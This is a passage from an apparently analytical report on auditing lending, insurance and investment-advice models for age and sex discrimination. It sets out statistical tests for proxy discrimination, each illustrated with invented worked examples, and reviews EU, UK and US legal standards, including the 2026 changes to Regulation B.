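For lending, Chhun and colleagues associate predictive parity with prudence, because it concerns whether approved borrowers repay, and error-rate parity with inclusion, because it concerns whether creditworthy people get loans. In their invented example, under predictive parity, the group with the lower repayment rate gets 40 loans, of which borrowers repay 38 and default on 2. Under error-rate parity, it gets 50 loans, of which borrowers repay 45 and default on 5. Switching to error-rate parity therefore gives loans to seven more creditworthy people and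 to three more people who can't repay them. The group gains if seven needless refusals would do more harm than three defaults.

Error-rate parity is only loosely associated with inclusion, however. A lender could satisfy it by refusing nearly everyone in both groups, so an auditor who cares about access also has to check how many suitable people get the product.

### Do safeguards shut people out?

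There is some evidence that vulnerable people have more trouble getting financial products. For the FCA's *Vulnerability review* (2024), the firm Critical Research surveyed 1,500 British adults. Among those with a characteristic of vulnerability, 25% said a provider had at some point turned them down for a product they felt suited them, compared with 11% of everyone else.

The survey can't show how many of these products were suitable. Its definition of vulnerability includes low financial resilience, and lenders have good reason to refuse some people with low incomes or heavy debts. One interviewee, Emily, kept applying for credit cards to pay off debts that built up after her partner moved out, and she accepted that lenders may have been right to refuse her. Lorraine's case is less clear. She lost her job while she and her husband were remortgaging, and the lender turned them down although,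 as she understood it, his income alone met its criteria.

Safeguards can also discourage people from asking for help. Only about four in ten vulnerable people had told any provider about their circumstances. Among those uncomfortable with doing so, 24% feared being treated differently and 23% feared a worse deal, according to MPA's *Many vulnerable customers do not get needed support*. Isaac, another interviewee, wouldn't tell his bank about his gambling addiction because he assumed it would "stop me from gambling", and he didn't want to deal with the problem that way. His case illustrates the simplest form of the paternalism objection, that adults have a right to make their own choices, including bad ones. A bank that overrides those choices may also lose the chance to help.

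But most people who did disclose their circumstances reported good results. In the FCA research, 74% said the provider asked the right questions and 58% said it made changes. These people may have spoken up because they expected it to help, so others might not do as well if they disclosed. According to the research, vulnerability can also limit a person's ability to act in their own interests, which is why firms sometimes step in. Respecting Isaac's choice is a weaker reason to let him gamble if the choice results from his addiction.

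Age alone is a much weaker reason to intervene. Suppose one in twenty customers over 80 needs protection from a bad investment. Making every customer over 80 wait until the next day delays nineteen people for each one it protects, which may be worthwhile. Refusing them all is much harder to defend, because it shuts out the other nineteen.

Firms can often find a better trigger than age. One seller of high-risk products in the FCA's 2026 review looked for customers whose deposits were high compared with their declared income, then considered each case. It closed the accounts of customers who had borrowed to trade, made welfare checks where frequent deposits raised concerns, and reviewed lower-risk cases further. The FCA presents all these steps, including the closures, as good practice.

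What happens after a refusal matters too. Only half the people turned down by providers said they got an explanation. When a lender refused Malik, who has anxiety, he had to contact it to find out that he qualified for a smaller loan. He took that loan and was happy with it. Emily got neither an explanation nor a referral to debt advice, and her debts kept growing. An auditor who counted only initial decisions would record the same result for both of them.

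## Which statistical tests separate a justified disparity from proxy discrimination?

The EU lets car insurers set prices by engine size but not by height, although both correlate with sex. A 2004 directive banned sex-based differences in individual premiums but let member states make an exception where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. In *Test-Achats*, the Court of Justice struck out the exception because it had no time limit. The European Commission then drew the distinction between engine size and height in its *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011), which explained what insurers had to change after the ruling. In the Commission's view, insurers can still use factors that correlate with sex if they are "true risk factors in their own right".

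One way to apply that phrase is to check whether a factor still predicts claims among drivers of the same sex. Imagine an insurer with 100 male and 100 female customers. Sixty of the men and 20 of the women drive cars with large engines, and 60 of the men and 20 of the women are tall. Their average yearly claims are as follows.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Large engine | €600 | €500 |
| Small engine | €400 | €300 |
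| Tall | €520 | €340 |
| Short | €520 | €340 |

An insurer that ignored sex would find that engine size and height both predict claims. Drivers with large engines cost €575 on average and other drivers €333, while tall drivers cost €475 and short ones €400. But among men alone, or women alone, a large engine still adds €200 and height adds nothing, because height is only a proxy for sex.

Engine size is partly a proxy too. A large engine adds €200 to a driver's claims, but drivers with large engines average €242 more in claims than those with small ones, because most of them are men, whose claims are higher whatever they drive. If the insurer bases its prices on those averages, the gap in price will be €42 larger than engine size justifies. The guidelines include no rule for handling that €42.

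An auditor also has to establish that the model uses the suspected proxy. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) defines proxy discrimination as the presence of correlates of a protected class that causally influence the output. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) points out that using a proxy must also lead to less favourable treatment of the protected group. Engine size and height both meet these conditions if an insurer charges for them, so the auditor still needs a way to separate the legitimate part of their effect from the rest.

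A few proxies are so close to the protected trait that no statistical test is needed. Weerts and colleagues explain that EU law can treat a factor "inseparably linked" to a protected trait as the trait itself, as it does with pregnancy and sex. For age, a flag for "has reached state pension age" would be a strong candidate.

### Testing each input against its purpose

The US Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977). A prison system required its guards to meet a minimum height and weight, which excluded many women. It argued that guards need to be strong and that bigger people are stronger. The court accepted that strength could be a legitimate requirement but ruled against the prison system, which could have tested strength directly and had not shown how height and weight related to the strength the job needed.

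Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Accountability*, turn this reasoning into the "input accountability test". The auditor first identifies the legitimate target, in this case strength. The next step is to use records of existing guards to split the input into a part that strength explains and a remainder, ε:

height = α × strength + ε.

Finally, the auditor checks whether ε correlates with sex. If women are shorter than equally strong men, ε will correlate with sex, and the employer should stop using height. An input can pass even if it leads the employer to hire more men, as long as it does so because more men are strong enough.

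Bartlett and colleagues tried the test on 800 simulated guards. In their simulation, women were weaker than men on average but also shorter than men of the same strength. After controlling for strength, women were still about 35 percentage points less likely than men to meet a height requirement of 5 feet 10 inches, so the requirement failed the test. A measurement of muscle mass passed because, although it misjudged some people, it was equally wrong about men and women.

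The same method works for an advice firm that wants a stand-in for time horizon. Suppose the firm with 1,000 younger and 1,000 older clients considers treating all retired clients as needing their money soon. If 210 of the 300 older clients with a long horizon have retired, compared with 8 of the 800 younger clients with a long horizon, retirement fails the test, because the firm would misclassify 70% of the older group but 1% of the younger group.

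The firm could instead ask, "Do you expect to withdraw this money within five years?" Suppose 90% of short-horizon clients and 5% of long-horizon clients say yes, whatever their age. The question passes, although 645 older clients and only 220 younger ones say yes.

To run this test, an auditor needs the input, the protected trait and a good measure of the target for the same people. The last is usually the hardest to get, and a biased measure can hide bias in the inputs. Bartlett and colleagues cite an algorithm that used the cost of patients' care to measure how ill they were. Black patients had historically incurred lower costs for the same illnesses, so an input could look fair when compared with cost and still lead to worse care for them.

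A target that is merely noisy can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose borrowers with a steady income have a 90% chance of repaying a loan and those without one have a 60% chance, at any age. Eighty per cent of a lender's 45-year-old borrowers have a steady income, compared with 40% of its 25-year-olds. Once the lender knows whether a borrower has a steady income, age doesn't help predict repayment, so income is a true risk factor. But among borrowers who repaid, 86% of the 45-year-olds had a steady income and only 50% of the 25-year-olds did. An auditor who used repayment as the target would therefore wrongly reject income. This happens because repayment depends partly on luck, so two people who both repaid may not have been equally creditworthy. A better estimate of creditworthiness, perhaps from borrowers' cash flow, would reduce the error.

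The test also won't reveal that an employer has set its requirement too high. If guards need a strength score of 60 and the prison requires 80, a perfectly accurate strength exam passes the test while excluding many women who could do the job.

Testing inputs one at a time can also miss a strong proxy formed by several weaker ones. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018) found that, in a model with 90 inputs, the single input most strongly associated with race had an association of 0.73, while a combination of 58 inputs reached 0.85. An auditor should therefore test the model's final score as well.

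### Comparing people at equal risk

Risk-adjusted regression, which Jung and colleagues used to study police searches in New York, tests the decision instead of the inputs. It compares the groups' decision rates among people with the same estimated risk.

For example, a lender might have 1,000 younger and 1,000 older applicants, with the older applicants being lower credit risks on average, as they were in the American mortgage data.

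| Chance of repaying | Younger applicants approved | Older applicants approved |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 360 of 400 (90%) | 640 of 800 (80%) |
| 80% | 360 of 600 (60%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Everyone | 720 of 1,000 (72%) | 720 of 1,000 (72%) |

The lender satisfies unconditional parity exactly. But at each level of risk, the odds of approval for older applicants are only 0.44 times those for younger ones (4 against 9 in the first row, 0.67 against 1.5 in the second). In the earlier police-search model, θ for older applicants is the logarithm of 0.44, or −0.81. The lender is holding older applicants to a higher standard, but the overall approval rates don't show it because older applicants have better finances.

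A simpler check compares approved borrowers' repayment rates across groups, but this can mislead. Jung and colleagues imagine a bank that lends to everyone with at least a 90% chance of repaying. Its white applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance, and its black applicants either a 99% or a 50% chance. Black borrowers then repay more often, which suggests that the bank held them to a higher standard, although it applied the same rule to everyone. Comparing applicants with equal risk avoids this mistake.

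Risk-adjusted regression needs a decision with a clear aim and a record of whether the decision achieved it. Lenders have no such record for refused applicants, so the auditor has to assume they would have repaid as often as approved applicants who look the same on paper. That assumption is false if loan officers noticed something they didn't write down. To see how much this might matter, Jung and colleagues created artificial police data with a known answer and deleted 20 of the recorded circumstances of each stop. When they made the same allowance for a hidden factor as they had in the real data, their range of estimates included the right answer. This is reassuring about police searches, but a hidden factor in lending could be stronger.

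A more basic limitation is that the test can't detect a difference in treatment that matches risk but is still illegal, because the estimate of risk can include the protected trait. Jung and colleagues include it deliberately, since leaving it out can make the estimates less accurate. But a car insurer that charged men and women what each group cost to insure would pass the test, because people with equal risk would pay the same, even though *Test-Achats* ended this practice. An American credit-scoring system that deducted points from applicants over 62 because they defaulted more often would also pass, while violating Regulation B.

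### Including the protected trait and averaging it out

Deleting sex from an insurer's data doesn't prevent proxy discrimination, because the model can infer sex from the remaining data. It can be better to include sex when fitting the model, so that the model doesn't attribute its effect to other inputs, and then remove its influence from the predictions. Bartlett and colleagues describe a method for doing this with any protected trait, which the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed in 2011. After fitting the model with the trait included, the firm makes every prediction as if the person had the trait's average value.

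Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, developed a similar approach for insurers. Let μ(x, d) be the expected claims of someone with permitted characteristics x and protected trait d. An insurer that ignores the trait in effect charges

μ(x) = sum over d of μ(x, d) × P(d | x).

The last term is the chance that someone with characteristics x is, for instance, a man. It differs between drivers with large and small engines, and that is how the proxy discrimination gets in. The discrimination-free price replaces it with a weight P*(d) that is the same for everyone:

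h(x) = sum over d of μ(x, d) × P*(d).

Half of the invented insurer's customers are men, so the weights are 0.5 each. The price for a large engine is then 0.5 × €600 + 0.5 × €500 = €550, and the price for a small one is €350.

| Pricing method | Large engine | Small engine | Average man pays | Average woman pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses sex | €600 (men), €500 (women) | €400 (men), €300 (women) | €520 | €340 |
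| Ignores sex | €575 | €333 | €478 | €382 |
| Discrimination-free | €550 | €350 | €470 | €390 |

The price gap between engines is now €200, which is what the engine itself adds. If the insurer priced by height instead, the same method would give everyone a price of €430, and the charge for being tall would disappear. When the insurer prices by engine size, men still pay €80 more than women on average, because more men have large engines.

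The comparison with the second row also shows that when pricing ignores sex, drivers with large engines pay €25 too much and the rest pay about €17 too little. *A scalable toolbox for exposing indirect discrimination in insurance rates* (2025) likewise sorts policyholders by "proxy vulnerability", which would help an auditor decide which customers to look at first.

This method requires data on the protected trait for the people whose records were used to build the model, but not for new customers. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) covers cases where the insurer has only privacy-protected versions of those data. Age data are easier to get, since financial firms usually know their customers' dates of birth.

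Whether the method is legal depends on the country. The Commission's guidelines let insurers collect information on sex and use it in aggregate calculations, provided that individual premiums don't differ because of it, which seems to allow the method. Bartlett and colleagues argue that a model that scores people differently by sex is unlawful disparate treatment under American law. Giving everyone the average value avoids this but makes the predictions less accurate, and the errors can disadvantage qualified members of a protected group. Bartlett and colleagues would instead remove the offending input.

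Discrimination-free prices may also fail to cover the insurer's costs. Suppose a large engine adds €200 to a man's claims but only €100 to a woman's, so women with large engines cost €400. With weights of 0.5, the insurer collects €82,000 from its 200 customers and pays out €84,000. It can fix this by raising the weight on men to about 0.57. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) mentions this kind of adjustment as a legitimate reason to use weights that differ from the actual proportions of men and women.

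Averaging out age can't correct bias in the other inputs. A model trained on advisers' past recommendations will still use their biased "risk appetite" scores. The method also fails on the guessing tool's records, which contain no older clients with a long horizon, so the firm could only guess μ(long, older).

### Proxy discrimination without a gap, and the reverse

The insurer's discrimination-free prices differ between men and women on average, so they fail unconditional parity. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) shows that a price can be free of proxy discrimination and still fail all three main group tests.

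In one example, two permitted characteristics, X₁ and X₂, fully determine the distribution of a customer's claims, so the protected trait D adds no information once they are known. The average claim is X₁, and X₂ affects only how widely claims vary. The natural price is therefore X₁, whether or not the insurer knows D. But D correlates slightly with X₁ (0.1) and strongly with X₂ (0.9).

The price fails unconditional parity because X₁ correlates with D. It fails error-rate parity because customers with the same claims can have different average prices depending on D. It also fails predictive parity because, among customers who pay the same price, D still carries information about X₂, and therefore about how much their claims vary. An auditor who compared only average claims at each price would find no difference. Lindholm and colleagues accept that the model is unrealistic and present the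 result as a puzzle for discussion, but it still proves that failing these tests doesn't establish proxy discrimination.

They also object that unconditional parity would give insurers different rules depending on their customers. A company whose customers show a correlation of 0.1 between X₁ and D couldn't use X₁, while a competitor whose customers happened to show none could.

Proxy discrimination can also occur with no gap between groups. Suppose an insurer has 100 men and 100 women, and 75 of the women and 25 of the men drive long distances. Yearly claims are €300 for women with low mileage and €400 for women with high mileage. For men, they are €500 with low mileage and €600 with high mileage.

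In one example, an insurer prices by mileage and does not use sex. High mileage adds €100 to any driver's expected claims, but high-mileage drivers are also more likely to be women, which lowers the estimate by €100. These effects cancel, so everyone pays €450. A parity audit finds no difference between men and women, although the price depends on inferring the customer's sex. The discrimination-free prices are €500 for high mileage and €400 for low mileage. The average woman would then pay €475 and the average man €425, so removing the proxy discrimination creates a €50 gap.

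*What is fair?* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2024) treats proxy discrimination, which concerns how an insurer arrives at a price, as a separate problem from demographic disparity, which concerns how prices are distributed across groups. An auditor checking for both needs to measure each one separately.

### Tracing the routes from age to a decision

Causal methods start with a diagram of what affects what. In investment advice, age may affect the recommendation through the client's time horizon, through an adviser's impression of the client, or directly, if the tool uses date of birth. The auditor labels each route as permitted or forbidden and estimates how much of the gap in recommendations it accounts for.

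Kilbertus and colleagues (2017) call a variable "resolving" if the protected trait may legitimately affect the decision through it. Discrimination remains if the trait also affects the decision by a route with no resolving variable. Plečko and Bareinboim split a disparity into direct effects, indirect effects and "spurious" effects, which arise when something else influences both the trait and the outcome.

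The arithmetic is simple if every effect is a straight line. Suppose a tool recommends this percentage in shares:

10 + 1.5 × (years of horizon) + 4 × (adviser's score for risk appetite), minus 5 if the client is 65 or over.

The younger clients have an average horizon of 30 years and an average adviser's score of 7, compared with 10 years and 4.5 for the older clients. The average recommendation is 83% for the younger group and 38% for the older one, a gap of 45 points. Of that gap, 1.5 × 20 = 30 points come through horizon, 4 × 2.5 = 10 through the adviser's score, and 5 through the direct route.

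The 30 points are permitted, and the direct 5 have no obvious justification. Whether the 10 points in the middle are permitted depends on what the score measures. The auditor might permit them if the score records what clients said about risk, but they are forbidden if it records advisers' assumptions about old people. The score could easily mix the two, in which case someone needs to interview clients again or compare scores from different advisers.

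This method needs data on every important step in the diagram, and it assumes the diagram is right. If the firm's form defaults to "short" for pensioners, part of the 30 points comes from the form, but an auditor who drew a single arrow from age to horizon would permit all 30. Data from a single year also can't separate the effects of ageing from the effects of belonging to a particular generation. Today's 70-year-olds may have more generous company pensions than today's 35-year-olds will have at 70, which affects how much risk they can bear.

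Jung and colleagues doubt whether anyone can rigorously define the causal effect of race or gender on a decision, because these traits are largely fixed. This is less of a problem for age, because a firm can observe the same client at 60 and at 70 and see how the client's circumstances and the advice changed.

A less ambitious causal test is to change a suspected proxy in the client's file and see whether the output changes. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* notes that this is hard when the proxy is complex. A map of which pixels in a photograph influence a model may show that the model reacts to the person's face, but it can't show whether the model reacts to skin colour or to something else about the face. Free-text requests for financial advice pose the same problem, because a writer's age may show in many small choices of wording.

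### Is the difference too large?

All of these tests can miss a tool that treats age groups differently for a good reason but by too much. Sex itself should make no difference in car insurance, but age usually should make some difference in investment advice, so the auditor needs an estimate of how much.

The Commission recognised this in its 2011 guidelines, when EU law did not regulate insurers' use of age. Under a directive proposed in 2008, two people of different ages would not be in comparable situations for life insurance. Insurers could treat them differently, but the guidelines refer to "proportionate differences of treatment based on a sound risk assessment". A good reason to charge a 70-year-old twice as much as a younger customer would therefore not justify charging five times as much.

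Jung and colleagues describe a way to limit such effects that the legal scholar Ian Ayres suggested. The auditor includes a suspected proxy in the statistical model but caps its influence at a justifiable level. For example, a panel of experts might agree that each extra year of horizon supports at most 2 more percentage points in shares. If the tool adds 3, two clients whose horizons differ by 20 years will get recommendations 60 points apart when at most 40 are justified. Jung and colleagues warn that such caps are hard to determine and defend.

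*Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) proposes comparing competing models by their total "proxy power" and choosing the one with the least, and suggests that lawmakers might set caps over time. This approach suits traits that should have no effect on the decision, but it works badly for age in investment advice, because a client's answer to "When will you need this money?" predicts age well. A firm could reduce its model's proxy power by not asking the question, but its advice would get worse.

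A comparison with a benchmark is more useful. Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026), in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, subtract each customer's benchmark price, which reflects that customer's risk, from the premium the insurer charges. They then average the result within each protected group. An auditor of investment advice could replace the premium with the recommended percentage in shares, and the benchmark price with the percentage that the client's horizon and needs support. The excess is

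(actual gap between age groups) − (gap that the benchmark supports).

In a hypothetical example, a tool's recommendations depend only on horizon. An expert panel has set an acceptable range for each horizon, and the auditor uses the midpoint of each range as the benchmark.

| Years until the client needs the money | Share of younger clients | Share of older clients | Acceptable percentage in shares | Midpoint | Tool recommends |
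|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 40% | 0–20% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 20% | 40% | 30–60% | 45% | 10% |
| 30 | 70% | 20% | 60–100% | 80% | 85% |

On average, the tool recommends 62.5% in shares for younger clients and 25% for older ones, a gap of 37.5 points. The midpoints would give averages of 66% and 38%, a gap of 28 points, so the tool's gap is 9.5 points wider.

This tool passes conditional parity, because clients with the same horizon get the same recommendation at any age. It also passes the substitution test, and averaging out age would not change its recommendations. In a causal diagram, the whole gap is explained by horizon, the most clearly permitted route. But the tool wrongly treats a ten-year horizon almost like a three-year one, which affects twice as many older clients as younger ones.

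The excess depends on the benchmark, and the panel's ranges here are wide. A tool could stay within them at every horizon and produce an overall gap of anywhere from 12 to 44 points, so the 37.5-point gap alone doesn't prove that anything is wrong. The middle row does, because the tool recommends 10% in shares and the panel accepts nothing below 30%. An auditor should therefore compare the recommendation with the benchmark at each horizon as well as overall, which also catches errors at different horizons that cancel out in the overall gap.

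The benchmark can also show how much weight age itself should get. If a tool knows only a client's age, the midpoints support recommending 66% in shares to a younger client and 38% to an older one, because age is the tool's only clue to horizon. Once the client states a horizon, most of the reason for that 28-point difference disappears. If a tool started from 80% for a 70-year-old with a 30-year horizon and then subtracted 28 points for age, it would count horizon twice and recommend 52%, which is below the acceptable range. Age may still deserve some weight, for instance because an older client has fewer years of wages ahead, but the firm should have to show how much.

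Hansen and colleagues note that the result can change with the population used for the test. If 60% of the older clients had a ten-year horizon and 20% a three-year one, the same tool would have an excess of 16.5 points instead of 9.5. An auditor who tests a product before launch should therefore test it on the kinds of customers it is likely to attract, who may differ from the firm's existing ones.

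A benchmark must also leave out any factor the law forbids. If the car insurer's benchmark is each driver's true cost, with sex included, its discrimination-free prices appear to overcharge women by €50 on average and undercharge men by the same amount. Under EU law, this transfer from women to men is an intended result of the ban on sex-based pricing.

Lenders can get a benchmark from repayment records. Many credit scores use a scale on which a fixed number of points, such as 20, doubles the odds that the borrower will repay. The number of points a difference in risk supports is then

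20 × log₂(odds in one group ÷ odds in the other).

Suppose a scorecard gives applicants aged 45 to 61 ten points fewer than those aged 30 to 44. Among otherwise similar borrowers, the odds of repaying are 18 to 1 in the older group and 20 to 1 in the younger. That difference supports a deduction of about 3 points. Regulation B lets the lender use age for these applicants if its scoring system is statistically sound, but a deduction about three times as large as the evidence supports suggests that the system isn't.

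Statistical significance is a poor guide to whether an excess matters. Bartlett and colleagues repeated their muscle-mass test on 2 million simulated guards and found a statistically significant disadvantage for women of 0.13 percentage points, although they had built no bias into the simulation. The choice of formula for the margin of error can matter even more. UNSW BusinessThink's *A four-step framework* describes a test of 34 insurers based on Illinois premiums by postcode, in which a commonly used formula found proxy discrimination at none of the insurers and a corrected formula found it at all 34. The data were neighbourhood averages with inferred demographics, so the test is better evidence that the formula matters than that the insurers discriminated.

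Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, argue that auditors need measures of how material a discriminatory effect is. Their measure of proxy discrimination uses variance, according to *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026). For the insurer that prices by engine size and ignores sex, the differences between its prices and the discrimination-free ones have about 3% of the variance of its prices. The same effect accounts for €42, or 17%, of the price gap between large and small engines, though 3% sounds negligible. Others can judge much more easily whether the effect is too large if the auditor reports it in euros or in percentage points of a client's portfolio.

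## How is a disparity justified in law, and what should an audit record?

Once an auditor has measured a gap, the firm still has to justify it in law. In the EU and the UK, it generally has to show that the difference serves a legitimate aim by suitable and necessary means. In the US, the test has traditionally been whether a practice meets a business need and whether a less discriminatory one would meet it as well, but the main federal regulation on credit discrimination has not included that test since July 2026.

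### Legitimate aim, suitability and necessity

The European test developed mostly in employment cases. *Bilka* (1986) concerned a German department store whose pension scheme excluded most part-time staff, who were mainly women. The Court of Justice held that the store had to show that its policy met a real business need and was suitable and necessary for meeting that need. The UK's Equality Act 2010 sets much the same test, requiring "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim".

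Whether a policy is justified can depend on its aim. German law barred dentists over 68 from treating patients in the public insurance system. In *Petersen* (2010), the Court of Justice held that Germany couldn't justify this as a way to protect patients from ageing dentists, because these dentists could still treat private patients. But the rule could be lawful if its aim was to share work between generations. An auditor should therefore ask the firm to state its aim before anyone sees the figures.

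A measure is necessary only if nothing less harmful would achieve the aim about as well. A lender that worries about borrowers' incomes in retirement can ask what their pensions will be, so it would struggle to show that it needs a maximum age.

The UK allows this defence even for direct age discrimination. In *Seldon* (2012), a law firm made a partner retire after he turned 65. The Supreme Court held that an employer defending direct age discrimination needs an aim in the public interest, such as giving younger staff a chance of promotion. Saving money would not be enough by itself. It is unclear how far this stricter rule applies outside employment.

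British financial firms can often rely on the act's exception for age in financial services instead of the general defence. But a firm that assessed risk without relevant and trustworthy information would have to rely on the general defence.

### When a proxy counts as the trait itself

Direct discrimination by race or sex usually cannot be justified, so it matters whether using a proxy counts as direct discrimination. In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Hilde Weerts and three co-authors propose that it counts only if the proxy is inextricably linked to the protected trait and the system actually uses it. If both conditions hold and the person is treated worse as a result, the firm generally cannot justify the difference.

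In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people swim free once they reached state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Peter James and his wife were both 61, but only he had to pay. The council wanted to help people whose incomes had fallen in retirement, but the House of Lords ruled that it had directly discriminated on the basis of sex.

Pension eligibility can also be a proxy for age. Danish law denied a severance payment to dismissed workers who could draw an old-age pension from their employer. In *Andersen* (2010), the Court of Justice held that this criterion was inextricably linked to age, so the rule was direct discrimination. Because the trait was age, Denmark could still try to justify the rule, but the Court held that it went further than necessary because it also denied the payment to people who wanted to keep working.

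A loose connection between a criterion and a protected trait isn't enough to show discrimination. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender asked a borrower born in Bosnia for extra proof of identity. The Court of Justice found no discrimination by ethnic origin, because a person's country of birth doesn't establish their ethnicity.

For the advice firm, the answer to "when will you need this money?" probably wouldn't count as age itself, because people of any age can give any answer. It is much less clear how a court would treat a score that a model builds from dozens of weak proxies.

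### Searching for a less discriminatory model

In the United States, the official commentary on Regulation B for decades contained a similar test for neutral lending practices. Under the old wording, which NCLC quotes, a practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group could be unlawful unless it met "a legitimate business need that cannot reasonably be achieved as well" by less harmful means. For example, a minimum income for an overdraft might exclude more women than men, but would probably be lawful if income was related to creditworthiness.

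The last part of this test resembles Europe's necessity requirement, but the main difference is who has to prove it. A European firm must show that its policy is necessary, whereas in American employment and housing cases the person challenging a policy generally has to identify the better alternative.

Finding an alternative to a scoring model can mean building and comparing many versions of it. For example, a lender might test its current model and two others on past applicants.

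| Model | Creditworthy younger applicants refused | Creditworthy older applicants refused | Gap | Other applicants approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 160 of 800 (20%) | 80 of 800 (10%) | 10 points | 60 of 400 (15%) |
| With rent payments added | 120 of 800 (15%) | 96 of 800 (12%) | 3 points | 60 of 400 (15%) |
| With a lower pass mark | 96 of 800 (12%) | 48 of 800 (6%) | 6 points | 100 of 400 (25%) |

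The model with rent payments is a less discriminatory alternative. It narrows the gap, refuses fewer creditworthy applicants overall and approves no more bad risks, although it refuses 16 more creditworthy older applicants. Lowering the pass mark also narrows the gap, but the lender could object that this would lead to 40 more bad loans.

Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, turn this comparison into an optimisation problem. Let m be the share of creditworthy applicants whom a model refuses and f the share of other applicants whom it approves. Applied to this lender, the task is to

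minimise |m(younger) − m(older)|, subject to m ≤ m₀ and f ≤ f₀,

where m₀ and f₀ are the current model's overall rates. Their method either finds a model with a smaller gap or proves that none exists. The proof covers only linear models, which add up points for each characteristic as a traditional scorecard does, and only the data the lender already has. It could not rule out a better model that used rent payments if the lender had never collected them.

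Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2025) point out in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that a model can look less discriminatory on past applicants without being so for new ones. Suppose a lender tries 100 models that all have a true gap of 10 points, testing each on a separate sample of the size above. By chance, the best will typically appear to have a gap of about 5.5 points. The lender should therefore check the model it picks on applicants it didn't use in the search.

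Laufer and his co-authors conclude that no formula can fully define a less discriminatory algorithm, so the law also needs a standard of reasonableness. They find that an exhaustive search for such an algorithm can be computationally infeasible, but they consider this a weak excuse for not searching at all.

For an advice tool, an alternative should count only if the advice remains at least as suitable. Business need is the wrong constraint because the firm could narrow its age gap at no cost to itself by selling growth portfolios to older clients who need their money soon.

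### The American retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". (Chhun and colleagues misdate the order to August.) In November 2025, the CFPB proposed removing disparate impact from Regulation B. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received opposed the change, but the CFPB adopted it. The final rule was published on 22 April 2026 and took effect on 21 July.

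The CFPB's main argument is that the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans only intentional discrimination. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under laws that refer to the effects of an action, such as the Fair Housing Act, which covers conduct that would "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The credit act, by contrast, only bans discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics.

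Opponents can reasonably reply that in *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court also allowed disparate-impact claims under a section of the Fair Housing Act that lacks such wording and covers property transactions, including home loans. The CFPB answers that this section exempts appraisers who consider factors other than protected characteristics, an exemption that would be pointless unless neutral practices could break the law. It finds no comparable exemption in the credit act. The credit act does allow lenders to use age in a statistically sound scoring system, but using age openly would otherwise be disparate treatment, so that exemption is little evidence that neutral practices can violate the act.

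Congress's records support the opponents. A 1976 Senate report on the credit act said that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices, and cited *Griggs*, the case about high-school diplomas, as a guide. The CFPB gives the report less weight than the text of the act. Two federal appeals courts have held that the act allows disparate-impact claims, although the CFPB points out that neither court analysed the act's wording.

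The CFPB worries that fear of disparate-impact liability leads lenders to consider protected traits when they design policies, and to avoid innovations that might widen access to credit. But consumer groups and state officials argued that disparate-impact claims are especially important for complex AI models. Their concern seems well founded, because the regulation now covers only intentional proxies, and a model can learn to use a proxy without anyone intending it.

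The rule also restricts programmes that deliberately favour disadvantaged borrowers. For-profit lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for them. Age is not on that list, so a lender could still offer a programme for older borrowers. But according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), the lender would need evidence that each participant would otherwise be refused credit because of the characteristic they share.

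Fair-housing groups and two companies filed the first of two lawsuits against the rule in Washington in May, and the Massachusetts case that Rouzer announced followed in October. The Washington complaint, National Fair Housing Alliance's *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), describes the rule as contrary to fifty years of consistent authority. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and the schedule for written arguments runs until 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, predicts that the dispute will reach the Supreme Court and that the conservative majority may well agree with the CFPB. In the meantime, courts don't have to defer to the CFPB's reading of the act, so borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims under it and ask a judge to reject that reading.

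A claim about age is safer under state law, because the federal Fair Housing Act doesn't cover age. Greenberg Traurig names New York and Illinois among the states where courts and enforcement agencies have accepted disparate-impact claims over credit. New York's financial regulator reminded lenders of this on the day the CFPB published its rule. NCLC also lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strong laws on credit discrimination. A national lender therefore still has reason to measure gaps and look for alternatives.

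### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU has postponed its main duties on bias in AI. Providers of high-risk systems were due to comply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment moved the date for credit scoring and for life and health insurance to 2 December 2027 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). Existing discrimination law still applies to these systems.

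Article 10 of the act requires providers to look for and correct bias in training, validation and testing data. Chhun and colleagues argue that this duty must also cover a system's outputs, because that is where discrimination would appear. Providers must also design the system so that people can oversee it and override its decisions. This safeguard is limited, because staff often trust automated recommendations too much and have biases of their own.

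None of these duties requires equal approval rates or prices. A lender that finds a gap between 35-year-olds and 70-year-olds must investigate whether it could be unlawful discrimination, but may keep a difference the law allows.

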